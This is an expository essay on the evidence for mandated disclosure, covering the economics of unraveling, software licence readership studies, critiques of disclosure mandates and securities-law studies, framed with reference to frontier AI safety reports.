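# Mandated disclosure: what the evidence shows, and what it implies for frontier AI safety reports

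## Why governments mandate disclosure, and how its effects are measured

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty to give information to customers, investors, the public or a government agency, with no rule on what the firm must do afterwards. A listed company must publish its accounts, a food manufacturer must print the fat content on the packet, and a factory must report how many pounds of toxic chemicals it released. The law does not require the company to earn more, the manufacturer to use less fat or the factory to pollute less. Any such change depends on how people respond to the information and on the firm's concern for its reputation.

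In the United States, Congress required accurate labels on food ingredients in 1906, after journalists described filthy meatpacking plants. After the crash of 1929, it required companies that sold stock to reveal their earnings and liabilities. But disclosure became a mainstream tool of regulation only from the mid-1980s, according to *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), a study by researchers at Harvard and Boston University. The study compares disclosure with two older tools, standards and taxes. A standard tells a factory how much it may emit, and a tax puts a price on each tonne, so both give the factory a clear signal. Disclosure leaves the factory to work out what the public wants changed, if anything, so the result is harder to predict. The study's term, "transparency system", is slightly narrower than mandated disclosure because the facts have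 to reach the public, in comparable form and at regular intervals. Mandated disclosure also covers reports that only an agency sees.

Since 2025, lawmakers have placed disclosure duties on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (California's law sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training). The two main documents are the safety framework and the safety report. A safety framework covers the whole company and describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A safety report covers one model and gives its test results and safeguards; developers also call it a system card or model card, and California's law calls it a transparency report. The reason for requiring these documents is the usual one, that the maker knows the most about its product. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's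 governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote that developers hold the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks. They also called transparency necessary but insufficient, and pointed to tobacco companies that paid to spread doubt about the harms of smoking while their own research confirmed them.

### What sellers would reveal without a law

Sellers usually know more than buyers about what they sell. When buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, both sell at the same price, which benefits sellers of bad products and drives sellers of good ones out of the market. The economist George Akerlof described this in 1970, and economists call it the "lemons problem", after the American word for a bad used car. This seems to be a clear reason to require sellers to disclose what they know.

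Two 1981 articles complicated the case for mandates by showing that sellers who cannot lie may disclose everything voluntarily. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) gives the example of a box that buyers can see holds between 0 and 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller has counted them. He may not lie, but he may keep quiet or be vague. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have claimed seven and earned more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to give the true number. This holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, and so has the most to gain from misleading him. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can hide data about his product but cannot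 falsify it. Buyers respond with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", and the salesman does best to disclose everything.

With many firms, the best disclose first and the rest follow in order of quality, which is why the argument is called unraveling. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, and that disclosure is free. If every firm is silent, buyers pay the average, 50, so any firm above 50 gains by disclosing. Once those firms disclose, the average among the silent firms falls to 25, and so does the price buyers pay them. Every firm above 25 then discloses, and the process continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by disclosing.

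A cost stops the process partway. Let disclosure cost 10. A firm of quality q that discloses keeps q − 10. If every firm up to q stays silent, buyers pay each of them the average of the group, which is q/2. The firm at the boundary is indifferent between the two:

q − 10 = q/2, so q = 20.

Firms with quality above 20 disclose, while those below 20 stay silent and receive 10. A firm of quality 30 nets 20 by disclosing, but a firm of quality 15 would net only 5, so it does better to stay silent. The threshold is always twice the cost of disclosure, so no firm discloses if the cost is 50 or more.

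A mandate would add little here. The bottom fifth of firms would each have to spend 10 to prove their quality, which averages 10. Buyers were already paying the right average price for that group, though they could not tell a firm of quality 2 from one of quality 18. If real markets worked this way, a law against lying would be nearly enough, and the case for compulsory disclosure would be weak.

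The result holds in real markets only under several conditions. Buyers must be able to check the seller's claim. Anyone with a scale can check the weight stated by Grossman's diamond seller, but a patient can't test a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. The law must also punish false statements. In a later paper, *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, the result depends on antifraud statutes strong enough to keep sellers truthful.

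Disclosure must also take little money or effort, including effort by the reader. In Grossman's example, a doctor could fully explain his research on ulcers only by giving the patient about four years of medical school. Grossman proposed warranties as a substitute in such cases. A carmaker who cannot convey how well he builds his cars can still promise to pay when they break down.

The last condition is that buyers distrust a seller who stays silent. They can do so only if they know the seller has information to withhold, which is why Milgrom's result requires a buyer who can detect withholding. Smokers in the 1950s did not know what the tobacco companies had learned from their own research, so they had no particular reason to hold the companies' silence against them.

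Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this condition in a laboratory experiment. A sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Withholding bad news would have gained them nothing if receivers had been fully sceptical, but receivers' actions and stated beliefs showed that many were not sceptical enough. Senders' expectations of what receivers would do were accurate on average and closely correlated with how much they withheld. Receivers were insufficiently sceptical when they got no repeated feedback, as is normal for people buying a house or choosing a surgeon.

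The numerical example shows the effect of a modest shortfall in buyers' skepticism. If disclosure is free again, but buyers pay 30 for a silent firm's product instead of assuming the worst, every firm with quality below 30 stays silent. The average quality of these firms is 15, so buyers pay twice what their products are worth on average.

A laboratory game may overstate the problem because it has no journalists or rival sellers to warn the receiver. But there is similar evidence from shops and restaurants. Some Los Angeles restaurants chose not to display their hygiene grade in the window when they were free to leave it out. Salad dressings high in fat lost sales once American law made nutrition labels compulsory, which should not have happened if shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles.

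### From publication to changed conduct

A mandate takes away the seller's option of silence. Much has to happen after that. Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, argued that information must become part of the ordinary decisions of the people who use it and also of the firms that give it out. The sequence runs as follows:

1. The firm produces the information.
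2. Somebody reads it.
3. The reader understands it.
4. The reader acts on it, by buying elsewhere, for instance, or by complaining.
5. The firm notices, and changes what it does.

The number of buyers a notice influences shrinks at each step from reading to understanding to acting. If 40 buyers in 100 read a notice, half of those understand it, and a quarter of those who understand it act on it, then 5 buyers in 100 behave differently. That may be enough to make a firm that watches its margins closely respond, or it may be too few to distinguish from ordinary weekly variation in sales.

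In their earlier paper, Fung and colleagues asked what gets people past the middle steps. Readers take in facts that help them get something they already want, that they can understand, and that are available when and where they make decisions. Firms have limits too. A carmaker with a design cycle of three to four years cannot respond quickly to a fall in sales, even if its managers correctly guess that safety ratings caused it.

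Disclosure about chemicals in American workplaces went wrong at nearly every step of the sequence. A 1983 federal rule requires manufacturers to describe the hazards of the chemicals they sell, and employers to pass the descriptions on to workers in data sheets. In the studies that Fung and colleagues collected, only 51% of the sheets analysed were at least partially accurate in every section. Workers understood about 60% of the content. Those who seemed to understand it made limited use of it, and few of them could choose a safer employer. Still, 30% of employers in one survey had switched to safer chemicals in response to the rule. Chemical makers and the companies that bought from them had also come to use the data sheets in their dealings with each other.

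A disclosure rule can therefore change conduct even when its intended readers get little out of it. This can happen through intermediaries, who read disclosures on behalf of others and pass on a judgement. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, which Congress strengthened in 1989, makes American banks report their lending by race, gender, income and neighbourhood. Families looking for a loan have little use for these data, but advocacy groups used them to build public cases against particular banks and then negotiated with those banks. Bank regulators used the same data when a bank asked permission to merge.

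Fung and colleagues rate this system highly effective. Banks tended to improve their lending in the period before they applied for a merger, which suggests that a good share of the effect came from the regulators' power. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law review article on pollution rules, finds that disclosure duties often fail to improve the environment. It also finds that persuasion and market pressure do not drive the improvements that do occur, and that rules backed by a legal mechanism show the most promise.

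Disclosure can also change a firm's behavior before anyone reads it. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures, and food companies introduced healthier products well before nutrition labels became compulsory. Managers acted on guesses about how customers, investors or officials would react. The prospect of publication can help people inside the firm too. A safety officer who has failed for years to get money for a repair has a better argument once the accident rate is about to become public. But early promises alone are weak evidence, since some of the later reductions in reported pollution came from new ways of counting.

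The whole sequence holds only some of the time. Fung and colleagues rated eight American systems and found three highly effective, three moderately effective and two ineffective. These results probably overstate how well disclosure works in general, because they chose mature systems with strong public backing and plenty of research behind them. They also judged for themselves how well each system fitted its readers' habits, presumably knowing how the case had turned out. Some of the same researchers later examined eighteen policies in *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for. Some legal scholars go further and regard mandated disclosure as a failure in general.

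### Two ways to measure an effect

To measure the effect of a disclosure rule, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. Comparing outcomes before and after the rule gives a poor estimate, because prices, habits and technology also change for other reasons. Economists mostly use two methods to get a better estimate.

An event study uses share prices to estimate the effect of news. Suppose that over the past year a company's shares have tended to move 1.2% for every 1% that the market moves. On the day a regulator publishes the company's accident record, the market rises 1% and the shares fall 2%. Without the news, the expected change was a rise of 1.2%, so the "abnormal return" is −2 − 1.2 = −3.2%, a loss of $160 million for a company worth $5 billion. A result from one firm on one day is weak evidence, because share prices also move for no visible reason. If this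 share's return often differs from the expected return by 1.6%, a 3.2% difference is only twice that, so researchers average over many firms and dates.

The method works well when news surprises people on a known day, but badly when the news has leaked out over months of debate, as news of a new law usually has. A law also affects many firms on the same day, and their share prices then move together, so a hundred firms provide far fewer than a hundred independent observations. Share prices also reflect what investors expect to earn. When the first American figures on toxic releases came out, share prices fell at companies with surprisingly high releases, but that alone does not show that the air got cleaner.

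Difference-in-differences can follow the harm itself. It compares the change in a group that a rule covers with the change over the same period in a group that it does not. Say that one state makes employers publish their injury rates and its neighbour does not:

| Injuries per 1,000 workers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the rule | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| State without the rule | 38 | 33 | −5 |

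Injuries fell by 10 in the first state and by 5 in the neighboring state, which had no rule. The rule's estimated effect is the difference, a fall of 5.

The comparison is valid only if the two states would have moved in parallel without the rule. Researchers check whether they did so in earlier years, which provides useful evidence but not proof. Governments often mandate disclosure after a scandal or an unusually bad year, and a bad year tends to be followed by a more normal one whatever the government does. In those cases, some of the fall may well have happened without the rule.

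If employers fill in the injury forms themselves, publication gives them a reason to count fewer injuries. This is gaming: the published number improves, but the thing it is meant to measure does not. It would look like success in the table above. Hospital records would be a safer source.

Many evaluations use neither method and instead measure knowledge by asking people whether they noticed or understood a disclosure. This is a weaker test, because knowledge is an intermediate step and can increase without changing the final outcome. In 1988 Congress required large employers to give workers 60 days' notice before closing a plant. The notice is easy to understand, but studies found that it helped workers find new jobs only modestly, since knowing the closing date did not create other jobs or teach anyone how to look for one.

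People can also learn something from a disclosure and act on it without advancing the policy's goal. Fung and colleagues give the example of a shopper who uses a nutrition label to choose cookies low in calories but high in saturated fat. The label affected the shopper's choice but did little to reduce heart disease, which was Congress's aim. Conversely, if a firm cleans up before the first figures are published, a survey of readers would miss the whole benefit because nobody would have learned anything.

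The right test of a disclosure rule depends partly on its purpose. *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, a law review article, distinguishes rules with static aims, which are meant to help people choose among existing products, from rules with dynamic aims, which are meant to push sellers to offer better ones. It argues that evaluators should judge the two differently. Comprehension is close to the goal of a static rule but is a much weaker measure of whether a dynamic rule works.

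Outcome studies only work for harms common enough that researchers can measure a change. Food poisoning puts enough people in hospital every year for a change to show up in the records. A rule aimed at rare disasters could be in force for decades without researchers having enough cases to compare.

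## Software licence terms and the case that disclosures go unread

A disclosure rule could work with very few readers if their choices pushed the seller to treat everyone better. A software company that sells the same licence to all its customers cannot reserve good terms for those who read it. If enough customers compare licences and refuse the bad ones, the company loses more by driving them away than it gains by exploiting the rest, so everyone gets decent terms. Economists call this the informed-minority argument. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde applied it to standard contracts in 1979, and American scholars and judges have since used it as a reason not to intervene in fine print. In 1996 a federal appeals court enforced a restriction in a software licence that the buyer could see only after paying. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that competition among vendors, rather than revision by judges,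 protects consumers.

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) measured how many people read software licences. It used January 2007 records from a research company that logged every web page visited by a panel of American households, with their permission. The 2014 version of the study tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence, and most of those who did read no more than a small part of it. Even this is a generous count of readers, because it includes anyone who spent a single second on the licence page.

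A minority of that size gives a seller little reason to offer better terms. In Schwartz and Wilde's numerical example, a third of buyers were informed. Bakos and colleagues estimated the cost of promising maintenance and support, which buyers would like, and found that a company would do better to lose every buyer who reads the licence than to make that promise. They thought this would probably still be true with ten or even a hundred times as many readers.

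Suppose a program sells for $49, an extra copy costs nothing to make, and 1,000 people want it. If two of them read the licence and refuse it, the company loses $98. The company would have to offer better terms to all 1,000 customers, so winning those two back is worthwhile only if the terms cost less than 9.8 cents per customer. If 333 people read the licence and refused it, the company could spend about $16 per customer on better terms.

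Shoppers were more likely to open a licence when the product was free or came from a small company, which gave them more reason for suspicion. Older and richer shoppers also opened licences more often. People seem to have some sense of when reading is worthwhile, and for a cheap program from a known company it rarely is. Bakos and colleagues do not claim that low readership makes licences unfair, since a seller may keep its terms reasonable to protect its reputation.

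### Making the licence easier to find

Many sellers put their licences where a shopper would have to hunt for them, so easier access might have led more people to read them. The American Law Institute, a private body that drafts model rules for courts, took that view in 2009 and recommended that software sellers show their terms before purchase and make online buyers click "I agree" next to the text. Marotta-Wurgler's *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* tested the idea on the same browsing records, this time with 47,399 households and 81 sellers. Her *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (2012) also counted the clicks that separated the licence from the ordinary path to purchase. The table gives her figures for visits in which the shopper looked at five or more pages.

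| Position of the licence | Visits | Visits in which the shopper opened it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link beside a compulsory "I agree" button | 4,513 | 7 | 0.16% |
| One click from the path to purchase | 8,110 | 23 | 0.28% |
| Two clicks | 9,185 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Three clicks | 49,079 | 13 | 0.03% |
| Four clicks or more | 1,395 | 0 | 0% |

Shoppers opened licences more often when the link was nearer, but very few did. Of the 381 people who reached the checkout and had to click "I agree", 2 opened the licence. Across six ways of counting shoppers, the compulsory click raised readership by an average of 0.36 percentage points. Three companies showed buyers the full text. Shoppers at the checkout spent an average of 146 seconds on that page, where they often also had to enter their name and card number. The average licence was about 2,300 words long, which takes nearly eight minutes to read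 at 300 words a minute.

Among shoppers who opened a licence, one-sided terms had no visible effect on whether they bought the product. The table includes only 44 such visits, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. All of this evidence also comes from one market in one month of 2007.

A software licence is a contract that binds the buyer who clicks to accept it. It sets out what the buyer may do with the program and who bears the loss if it fails. A safety disclosure reports facts about a product or its maker and does not bind the reader. The licence studies are still relevant to disclosure because the shoppers they cover had good conditions for reading. They were about to spend their own money, and both the licence and a rival product were often a click or two away. If almost nobody reads under those conditions, a rule that relies on ordinary people reading long technical documents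 is unlikely to work. However, household browsing records cannot show what professional readers do. Few journalists have a reason to study a spreadsheet program's licence, but some have a reason to study a company's accounts or accident record.

### The general case against mandates

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argued that mandated disclosure "chronically fails to accomplish its purpose" and that failure is inherent in the technique. Their criticism covered loan terms and medical consent as well as unread contracts. They searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, found several hundred disclosure duties, and then surveyed other researchers' studies of whether such duties work. A law review published the article in 2011, and their book followed in 2014.

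*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) explains why lawmakers keep mandating disclosure. More information seems obviously helpful to people who face complicated choices, and a mandate appears to cost almost nothing. The book argues that mandates pass without opposition because they appeal both to people who want to preserve free choice and to companies that would rather disclose than face stricter rules. Because a notice seems harmless at worst, lawmakers add another whenever a new problem comes up.

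Firms then have to work out what the law requires, assemble the information and deliver it, and they may have their own reasons not to educate the customer. Formal compliance can achieve little. For example, an Illinois lending statute gives lenders a sentence of about 70 words on how to calculate unearned finance charges under "the Rule of 78ths". A lender that prints the sentence has met that duty, whether or not any borrower can follow it.

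Each disclosure is too long and too hard, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider call the overload problem. Many people lack the literacy or numeracy to use it, and many would rather not make the decision at all. *TMI?*, Bubb's (2015) review of their book, describes a study which found that employees typically spend less than an hour choosing their retirement investments. Richard Posner, a prominent American judge, admitted that he signed his home loan papers without reading them.

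Simplifying one disclosure does not solve the problem of having too many. A typical American mortgage closing involves 49. The federal consumer finance agency's clearer mortgage form did well in laboratory tests, but real borrowers still receive it in a pile that can exceed 100 pages. Ben-Shahar compares attention to common land on which every lawmaker grazes animals. Each new notice takes a little attention away from all the others, and no agency has the power to reduce the total number.

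In her review of the book, Marotta-Wurgler found the argument compelling because disclosure works only if several steps all succeed. The firm must choose the right facts, format and time, and the customer must then read, understand and use the information. Fixing one step achieves little if the others still fail.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also allege that mandates cost money and time, drive out better regulation, and can hurt the people they are meant to protect. Software licences show how mandates could hurt those people. Under the American Law Institute's proposal, a seller that displays its terms properly gains a presumption that courts will enforce them. Marotta-Wurgler warns that judges might then assume that a working market produced the terms and be more lenient with abusive ones. Customers would have a weaker complaint without having read any more than before. She raises this as a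 possibility and does not test it with her data.

Ben-Shahar's advice is to abandon mandated disclosure, on the ground that little is lost by giving up something that does not work.

### How the replies fare against the browsing data

Richard Craswell, a Stanford law professor who once worked for the Federal Trade Commission, agrees with roughly 85% of what Ben-Shahar and Schneider say. In *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, he objects that they never define success. If a rule improves the choices of 14% of consumers, whether it has failed depends on its cost and purpose. He also thinks their choice of cases favours their conclusion. They leave out disclosures that firms make voluntarily, and they mention "some moderate successes", particularly among rating systems, only in passing. Craswell's own examples of rules that may have worked include restaurant hygiene grades.

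Craswell's larger point, that a disclosure rule can succeed by changing what sellers offer, applies poorly to software licences. A seller could see from its own web traffic that almost nobody had opened the licence, so it had little reason to improve the terms. The point is stronger where someone other than the ordinary buyer, such as a regulator, puts pressure on sellers.

Bar-Gill (2015), in *Information and Paternalism*, concedes that the old style of disclosure was powerless, but argues that regulators can do much better by designing disclosures around how people think, and that disclosure should remain one of their central options. A letter grade or a graphic warning on a cigarette packet can affect someone who would never study a report. The licence studies do not refute this argument, because Marotta-Wurgler compared licences by how easy they were to find and did not test a shorter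 text or a rating. She thinks such changes might help, but doubts that even a well-designed set of them would produce the tenfold to hundredfold increase in readership needed for an informed minority.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider answer that a simple form cannot make a complicated choice simple. A single figure for the cost of a loan does not tell a borrower whether to accept a penalty for early repayment in exchange for a lower rate. Bar-Gill himself warns in *Smart disclosure* (2021) that people may draw false conclusions from a simple label, and that the label puts too much weight on one quality. For example, a notice that food is genetically modified may lead shoppers to think it is dangerous. His defence therefore works best for products whose most important quality can be expressed as a grade or a number.

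Radin (2014), in *Less Than I Wanted To Know*, asks what would happen to customers if the mandates disappeared. Lawmakers created many of them because firms that were free to write their own fine print exploited customers' inattention, which now also defeats disclosure. The licence studies support her premise, since hardly anyone reads software licences, which firms write themselves. But the studies give less reason to worry about the terms that result. In an earlier comparison of 515 software sellers, Marotta-Wurgler found that those who showed their terms only after payment did not offer more one-sided contracts than those who showed them beforehand. If the terms do need policing, a rule about the terms themselves might work, whereas another unread notice will not. Marotta-Wurgler keeps such a rule open as a last resort.

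Ben-Shahar's case is weakest on intermediaries. He writes that they largely substitute for mandated disclosure and do not need it for their work. That is plausible for a magazine that reviews toasters, which it can buy and test. But the advocacy groups that challenged American banks over their lending relied on figures that federal law required the banks to report. The New Republic's *Show Me the Money* describes a version of this approach for consumers, in which firms publish detailed data in a standard machine-readable format and apps compare it. Household browsing records would not show whether this approach works.

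*Disclosure as Distribution*, an essay from a symposium on the same debate, raises an objection that no evidence about reading could settle. Some people believe that respect for customers' autonomy obliges a firm to give them the facts, whatever they do with the information. By that standard, a firm has met its obligation even if nobody opens the notice. This may justify an inexpensive notice, but it is a poor reason for a rule meant to prevent injuries. The essay also notes that Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede that disclosure can help unsophisticated people when some of the other recipients are more expert. One of their examples is the securities market, where professional investors read company accounts and their trades help set the price everyone else pays.

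## Company reports to investors

A disclosure rule can protect shareholders who never read the accounts if professional investors push the share price close to what the company is worth. This makes securities (shares, bonds and other claims that companies sell to raise money) a better case for mandated disclosure than software licences. Economists have tested American securities disclosure rules since the 1960s.

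After the crash of 1929, Congress could have had federal officials judge whether each new share offering was a fair deal. It chose disclosure on the English model instead, as Sommer (1973), in *Required Disclosure in the Stock Market*, recalled when he was a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that enforces the rules. The Securities Act of 1933 covers new issues, and a company must file a detailed account of its finances before it sells them. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers trading in shares that already exist. It placed four duties on companies listed on a stock exchange:

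1. Register with the SEC, giving three years of accounts and the pay of directors and officers.
2. File regular financial reports, including the annual report known as Form 10-K, and report important events as they occur on Form 8-K.
3. Before shareholders vote, send them a "proxy statement" on the candidates for director, executive pay and the company's dealings with its own managers.
4. Report the shareholdings and trades of insiders, meaning officers, directors and large shareholders.

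Many companies published accounts before 1934, but Sommer noted that 38% of those listed on the New York Stock Exchange had not disclosed their sales. If unraveling had worked fully, investors would have penalized companies for withholding sales figures until nearly all of them disclosed them.

### The first sceptical tests

Stigler (1964), in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets*, asked whether people who bought new shares did better once the SEC was checking the paperwork. He took large new issues by industrial companies in 1923–28 and 1949–55 and followed their prices for five years, relative to the market. If a share rose 20% while the market rose 50%, it scored 120/150, or 80. These are the averages he published for common stock, the ordinary kind of share:

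| Years after issue | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues of 1923–28 | 81.9 | 65.1 | 56.2 | 52.8 | 58.5 |
| Issues of 1949–55 | 81.6 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

In both periods, buyers lost about a fifth of their money relative to the market in the first year. The later issues did better after that, but Stigler attributed most of the difference to the many companies that sold shares in 1928, just before the Depression. He concluded that registration "had no important effect on the quality of new securities sold to the public". He also guessed that the full cost of registration could reach 5% of an issue's value.

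Stigler compared shares issued before and after the rule, over a period that included a depression and a world war, and had no comparison group exempt from the rule. Joel Seligman, a historian of the SEC, adds that Stigler ignored dividends and did not match the two sets of shares for their sensitivity to market movements. Stigler's tabulation also contained errors. When the economists Irwin Friend and Edward Herman corrected them, the later issues did better than the earlier ones in all five years. In Stigler's own recalculation, they did better in four. Some of these differences were not statistically significant.

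The two sides also disagreed about why prices had become less scattered, and Stigler's data fit both explanations. After one year, the standard deviation of his scores was 43.7 for the early issues and 23.9 for the later ones. Stigler thought the SEC had kept new companies out of the market. Companies less than three years old made 38 of the 53 common stock issues of 1923–27, but only 6 of 26 in 1949–54. Friend and Herman thought buyers were better informed, so they met fewer surprises and had become reluctant to buy shares they could see were risky.

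The benefit is also hard to detect in buyers' returns. If investors expect managers to waste part of a company's profits, they pay less for its shares and can still earn a normal return. When a law reduces the waste, the gain goes to people who already own the shares when the market learns of it, because later buyers pay the higher price.

In 1973 the economist George Benston made a better comparison, between companies on the New York exchange that had published their sales before 1934 and those that had not. The law required more of the second group, but he found no sign that it had raised those companies' value. He also looked at share prices around the dates of annual filings, and argued that the reports came too late to be useful.

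Sommer replied that investors usually know a company's earnings weeks before the filing arrives, and that the filing keeps companies honest in the earlier announcement because false figures can bring legal liability. He also doubted that companies would disclose enough voluntarily. The SEC had recently required companies with several lines of business to report earnings for each. In a sample of 70 that did so in their filings, only 45 gave shareholders a breakdown in the annual report, and only 33 gave one similar to the breakdown in the filing. Sommer was defending his own agency and admitted that he was no statistician, but his point about timing was good.

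Binz and Graham (2022), in *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings*, compared Benston's two groups over the three days around each earnings announcement. They measured how far a share price moved for a given amount of good or bad earnings news. If investors trust the accounts more, the price should move more. Prices did move more after 1934, and the increase was larger for companies that had withheld their sales figures. The two groups' share prices had reacted similarly before the law, which supports the comparison.

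Companies were slow to start publishing their sales, but the reaction to earnings grew stronger immediately. It also grew more in industries and states where the SEC was more active. Both findings suggest that enforcement contributed more to the change than the sales figures did. Binz and Graham did not measure costs, so their result shows one benefit of the law but not whether its benefits exceeded its costs.

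### The extension of 1964

For thirty years, the 1934 law did not fully apply to the thousands of companies whose shares brokers traded among themselves, or "over the counter". Those that had made a large public offering since 1936 owed the first two of the four duties, and the rest owed none. In 1962 the SEC sampled over-the-counter companies and found that more than a quarter had issued no financial report that year. When the companies asked shareholders to vote on directors, 95% of the requests left out what managers were paid.

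Congress closed most of the gap in 1964 by applying all four duties to over-the-counter companies with at least $1 million in assets and 750 shareholders (later 500). In *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2005) collected weekly share prices for 1,196 of these companies from old issues of the newspaper *Barron's*. They sorted the companies by size and reporting habits at the start of 1963, before the bill was under serious discussion. The numbers below come from a shorter version of the paper (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jørgensen, 2006).

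| Group | Companies | Duties before | Duties after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the counter, large, not reporting | 240 | None | Four |
| Over the counter, large, already reporting | 738 | Two | Four |
| Over the counter, small, not reporting | 124 | None | None |
| Over the counter, small, already reporting | 94 | Two | Two |
| Listed on the New York or American exchange | 1,915 | Four | Four |

The first test was an event study of the weeks in which investors learned that a company had begun to comply. Filing deadlines depended on each company's financial year, so the news came out on different dates. This avoids the problem of a law that affects every share price on the same day. The event window ran for ten weeks because investors might have heard before the SEC's official announcement. The 562 companies that complied earned abnormal returns of about 3.5% on average. Their prices did not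 move unusually in the weeks before or after the window.

The median company in the first group was worth $9.1 million, so a gain of 3.5% was about $320,000. The president of the American Stock Exchange had told Congress that compliance would cost most companies $1,500 to $3,000 a year. He had a reason to keep the estimate low, since companies listed on his exchange already bore these costs and competed with companies that did not. But even if the true cost was ten times his estimate, the gain was much larger than the annual cost.

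The second test covered the 149 weeks from January 1963, when news of the SEC's findings may have begun to spread, to November 1965, when most companies had passed their deadline. The companies that went from no duties to four earned between 11.5% and 22.1% more than similar listed companies, and also did better than the over-the-counter companies with only two new duties. In the following 58 weeks, when there was little further news about the law, the over-the-counter companies earned no abnormal returns, which makes it less likely that they simply tended to outperform.

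Almost three years is a long period for an event study, and other events could have affected share prices during that time. The larger estimate also depends on statistical adjustments for company size, recent price trends and similar factors. Without them, the companies with four new duties still did better than the listed ones, but the difference could have been due to chance. The 3.5% result does not depend on these adjustments and is more reliable, though it captures only the gain that came when each company's compliance became known.

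A higher share price does not prove that the country became richer. Suppose a company's managers take $1 million a year in hidden perks, and disclosure ends the practice. Shareholders gain $1 million a year. If the perks were worth $1 million to the managers, the law has only moved money from managers to shareholders. If the perks were a company plane that the managers valued at $400,000 a year, the managers lose $400,000 and the country is $600,000 a year richer.

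Greenstone and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain was a transfer of this kind. But they found that sales and income grew faster from 1962 to 1966 at the companies with the most new duties than at listed companies, which suggests that managers were running them better. Other economists have suggested that investors accept a lower return on a company's shares when they know more about it, which would also raise the price even if managers did nothing differently.

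### Small companies that left

In 1999 regulators tried something similar with much smaller companies. The Bulletin Board was an electronic system on which brokers quoted prices for shares too small for the main exchanges. After a rise in fraud, a new rule let companies stay on the system only if they filed reports with the SEC. Bushee and Leuz (2005) studied the result in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, and Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, reported their counts. Of the 5,613 companies subject to the rule at the start of 1999, 1,920 (34%) still traded on the system in June 2001. Among those that had not filed before, 74% left the system rather than start filing.

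Most of the companies that left went to the Pink Sheets, a market with fewer requirements, where the number of quoted securities doubled to more than 6,000. Greenstone and colleagues cite losses of 6% to 25% in the market value of the companies that left. Those that stayed did better. Companies that started filing became easier to trade, as did those that had filed all along, whose share prices also rose. Bushee and Leuz interpret the existing filers' gains as a spillover, in which one company's disclosure raises confidence in others on the same market. Honest companies also benefit when suspect ones leave their market.

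The two studies differ mainly in the size of the companies. The average Bulletin Board company in Bushee and Leuz's sample was worth about $9 million in 2005 dollars. The average company with four new duties in 1964 was worth about $280 million, and the median $57 million. Much of the cost of preparing audited accounts is fixed, so a cost that is minor for a large company can outweigh the whole benefit for a small one. The small companies could also move to another market, and shareholders of those that left ended up with less information and a worse place to trade.

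In 2020, the SEC adopted a rule that barred brokers from publishing quotes for an over-the-counter share unless current information about the company was public. Bartlett and Honigsberg, in *When Disclosure Pays*, followed more than 3,000 securities whose issuers were not disclosing. About 800 issuers began disclosing before the September 2021 deadline, and the securities of the rest lost their public quotes. Brokers were willing both to buy and to sell about 90% of those securities before the change, and under 15% afterwards.

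Share prices rose 19.5% in three days at companies that first signalled they would comply, even at some that reported no revenue. Little in those reports can have pleased investors, so much of the rise probably came from learning that the shares would stay on the public market. Some may also reflect insiders choosing to comply because they knew their companies were sound. The study is good evidence that access to a market can make companies disclose, but weaker evidence of how valuable the disclosures are.

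### The same rule under strong and weak regulators

The European Union adopted two directives in the 2000s that tightened members' rules on insider trading and company reporting. A directive takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into national law, and countries did this at different times. *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2014) used the different dates to separate the effect of the rules from events that moved all European markets at once. Shares became easier to trade once a country put the directives into effect. The cost of raising capital also seemed to fall, but that result was less robust.

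The gains were larger in countries that enforced the new rules strictly, and occurred mostly in those that already had good regulation and well-staffed agencies. The gap between these countries and those with weaker regulation widened. A plausible reason, given in an earlier summary of this research (Leuz 2011), is that whatever had held regulators back under the old rules, such as a lack of money or political support, still held them back under the new ones. The study that measured the gains did not measure compliance costs, so it doesn't show whether the weaker countries were wrong to spend less.

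American rules also have mixed effects, even though one agency enforces all of them. *Do the SEC's Disclosure Rules Affect Shareholder Value?*, Ryu's doctoral thesis, found that about 61% of the SEC's final rules moved share prices significantly, but that the rises and falls roughly cancelled out. Rules were more likely to raise prices if they followed a scandal or crisis, or targeted companies that investors knew little about.

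### How a few readers set the price

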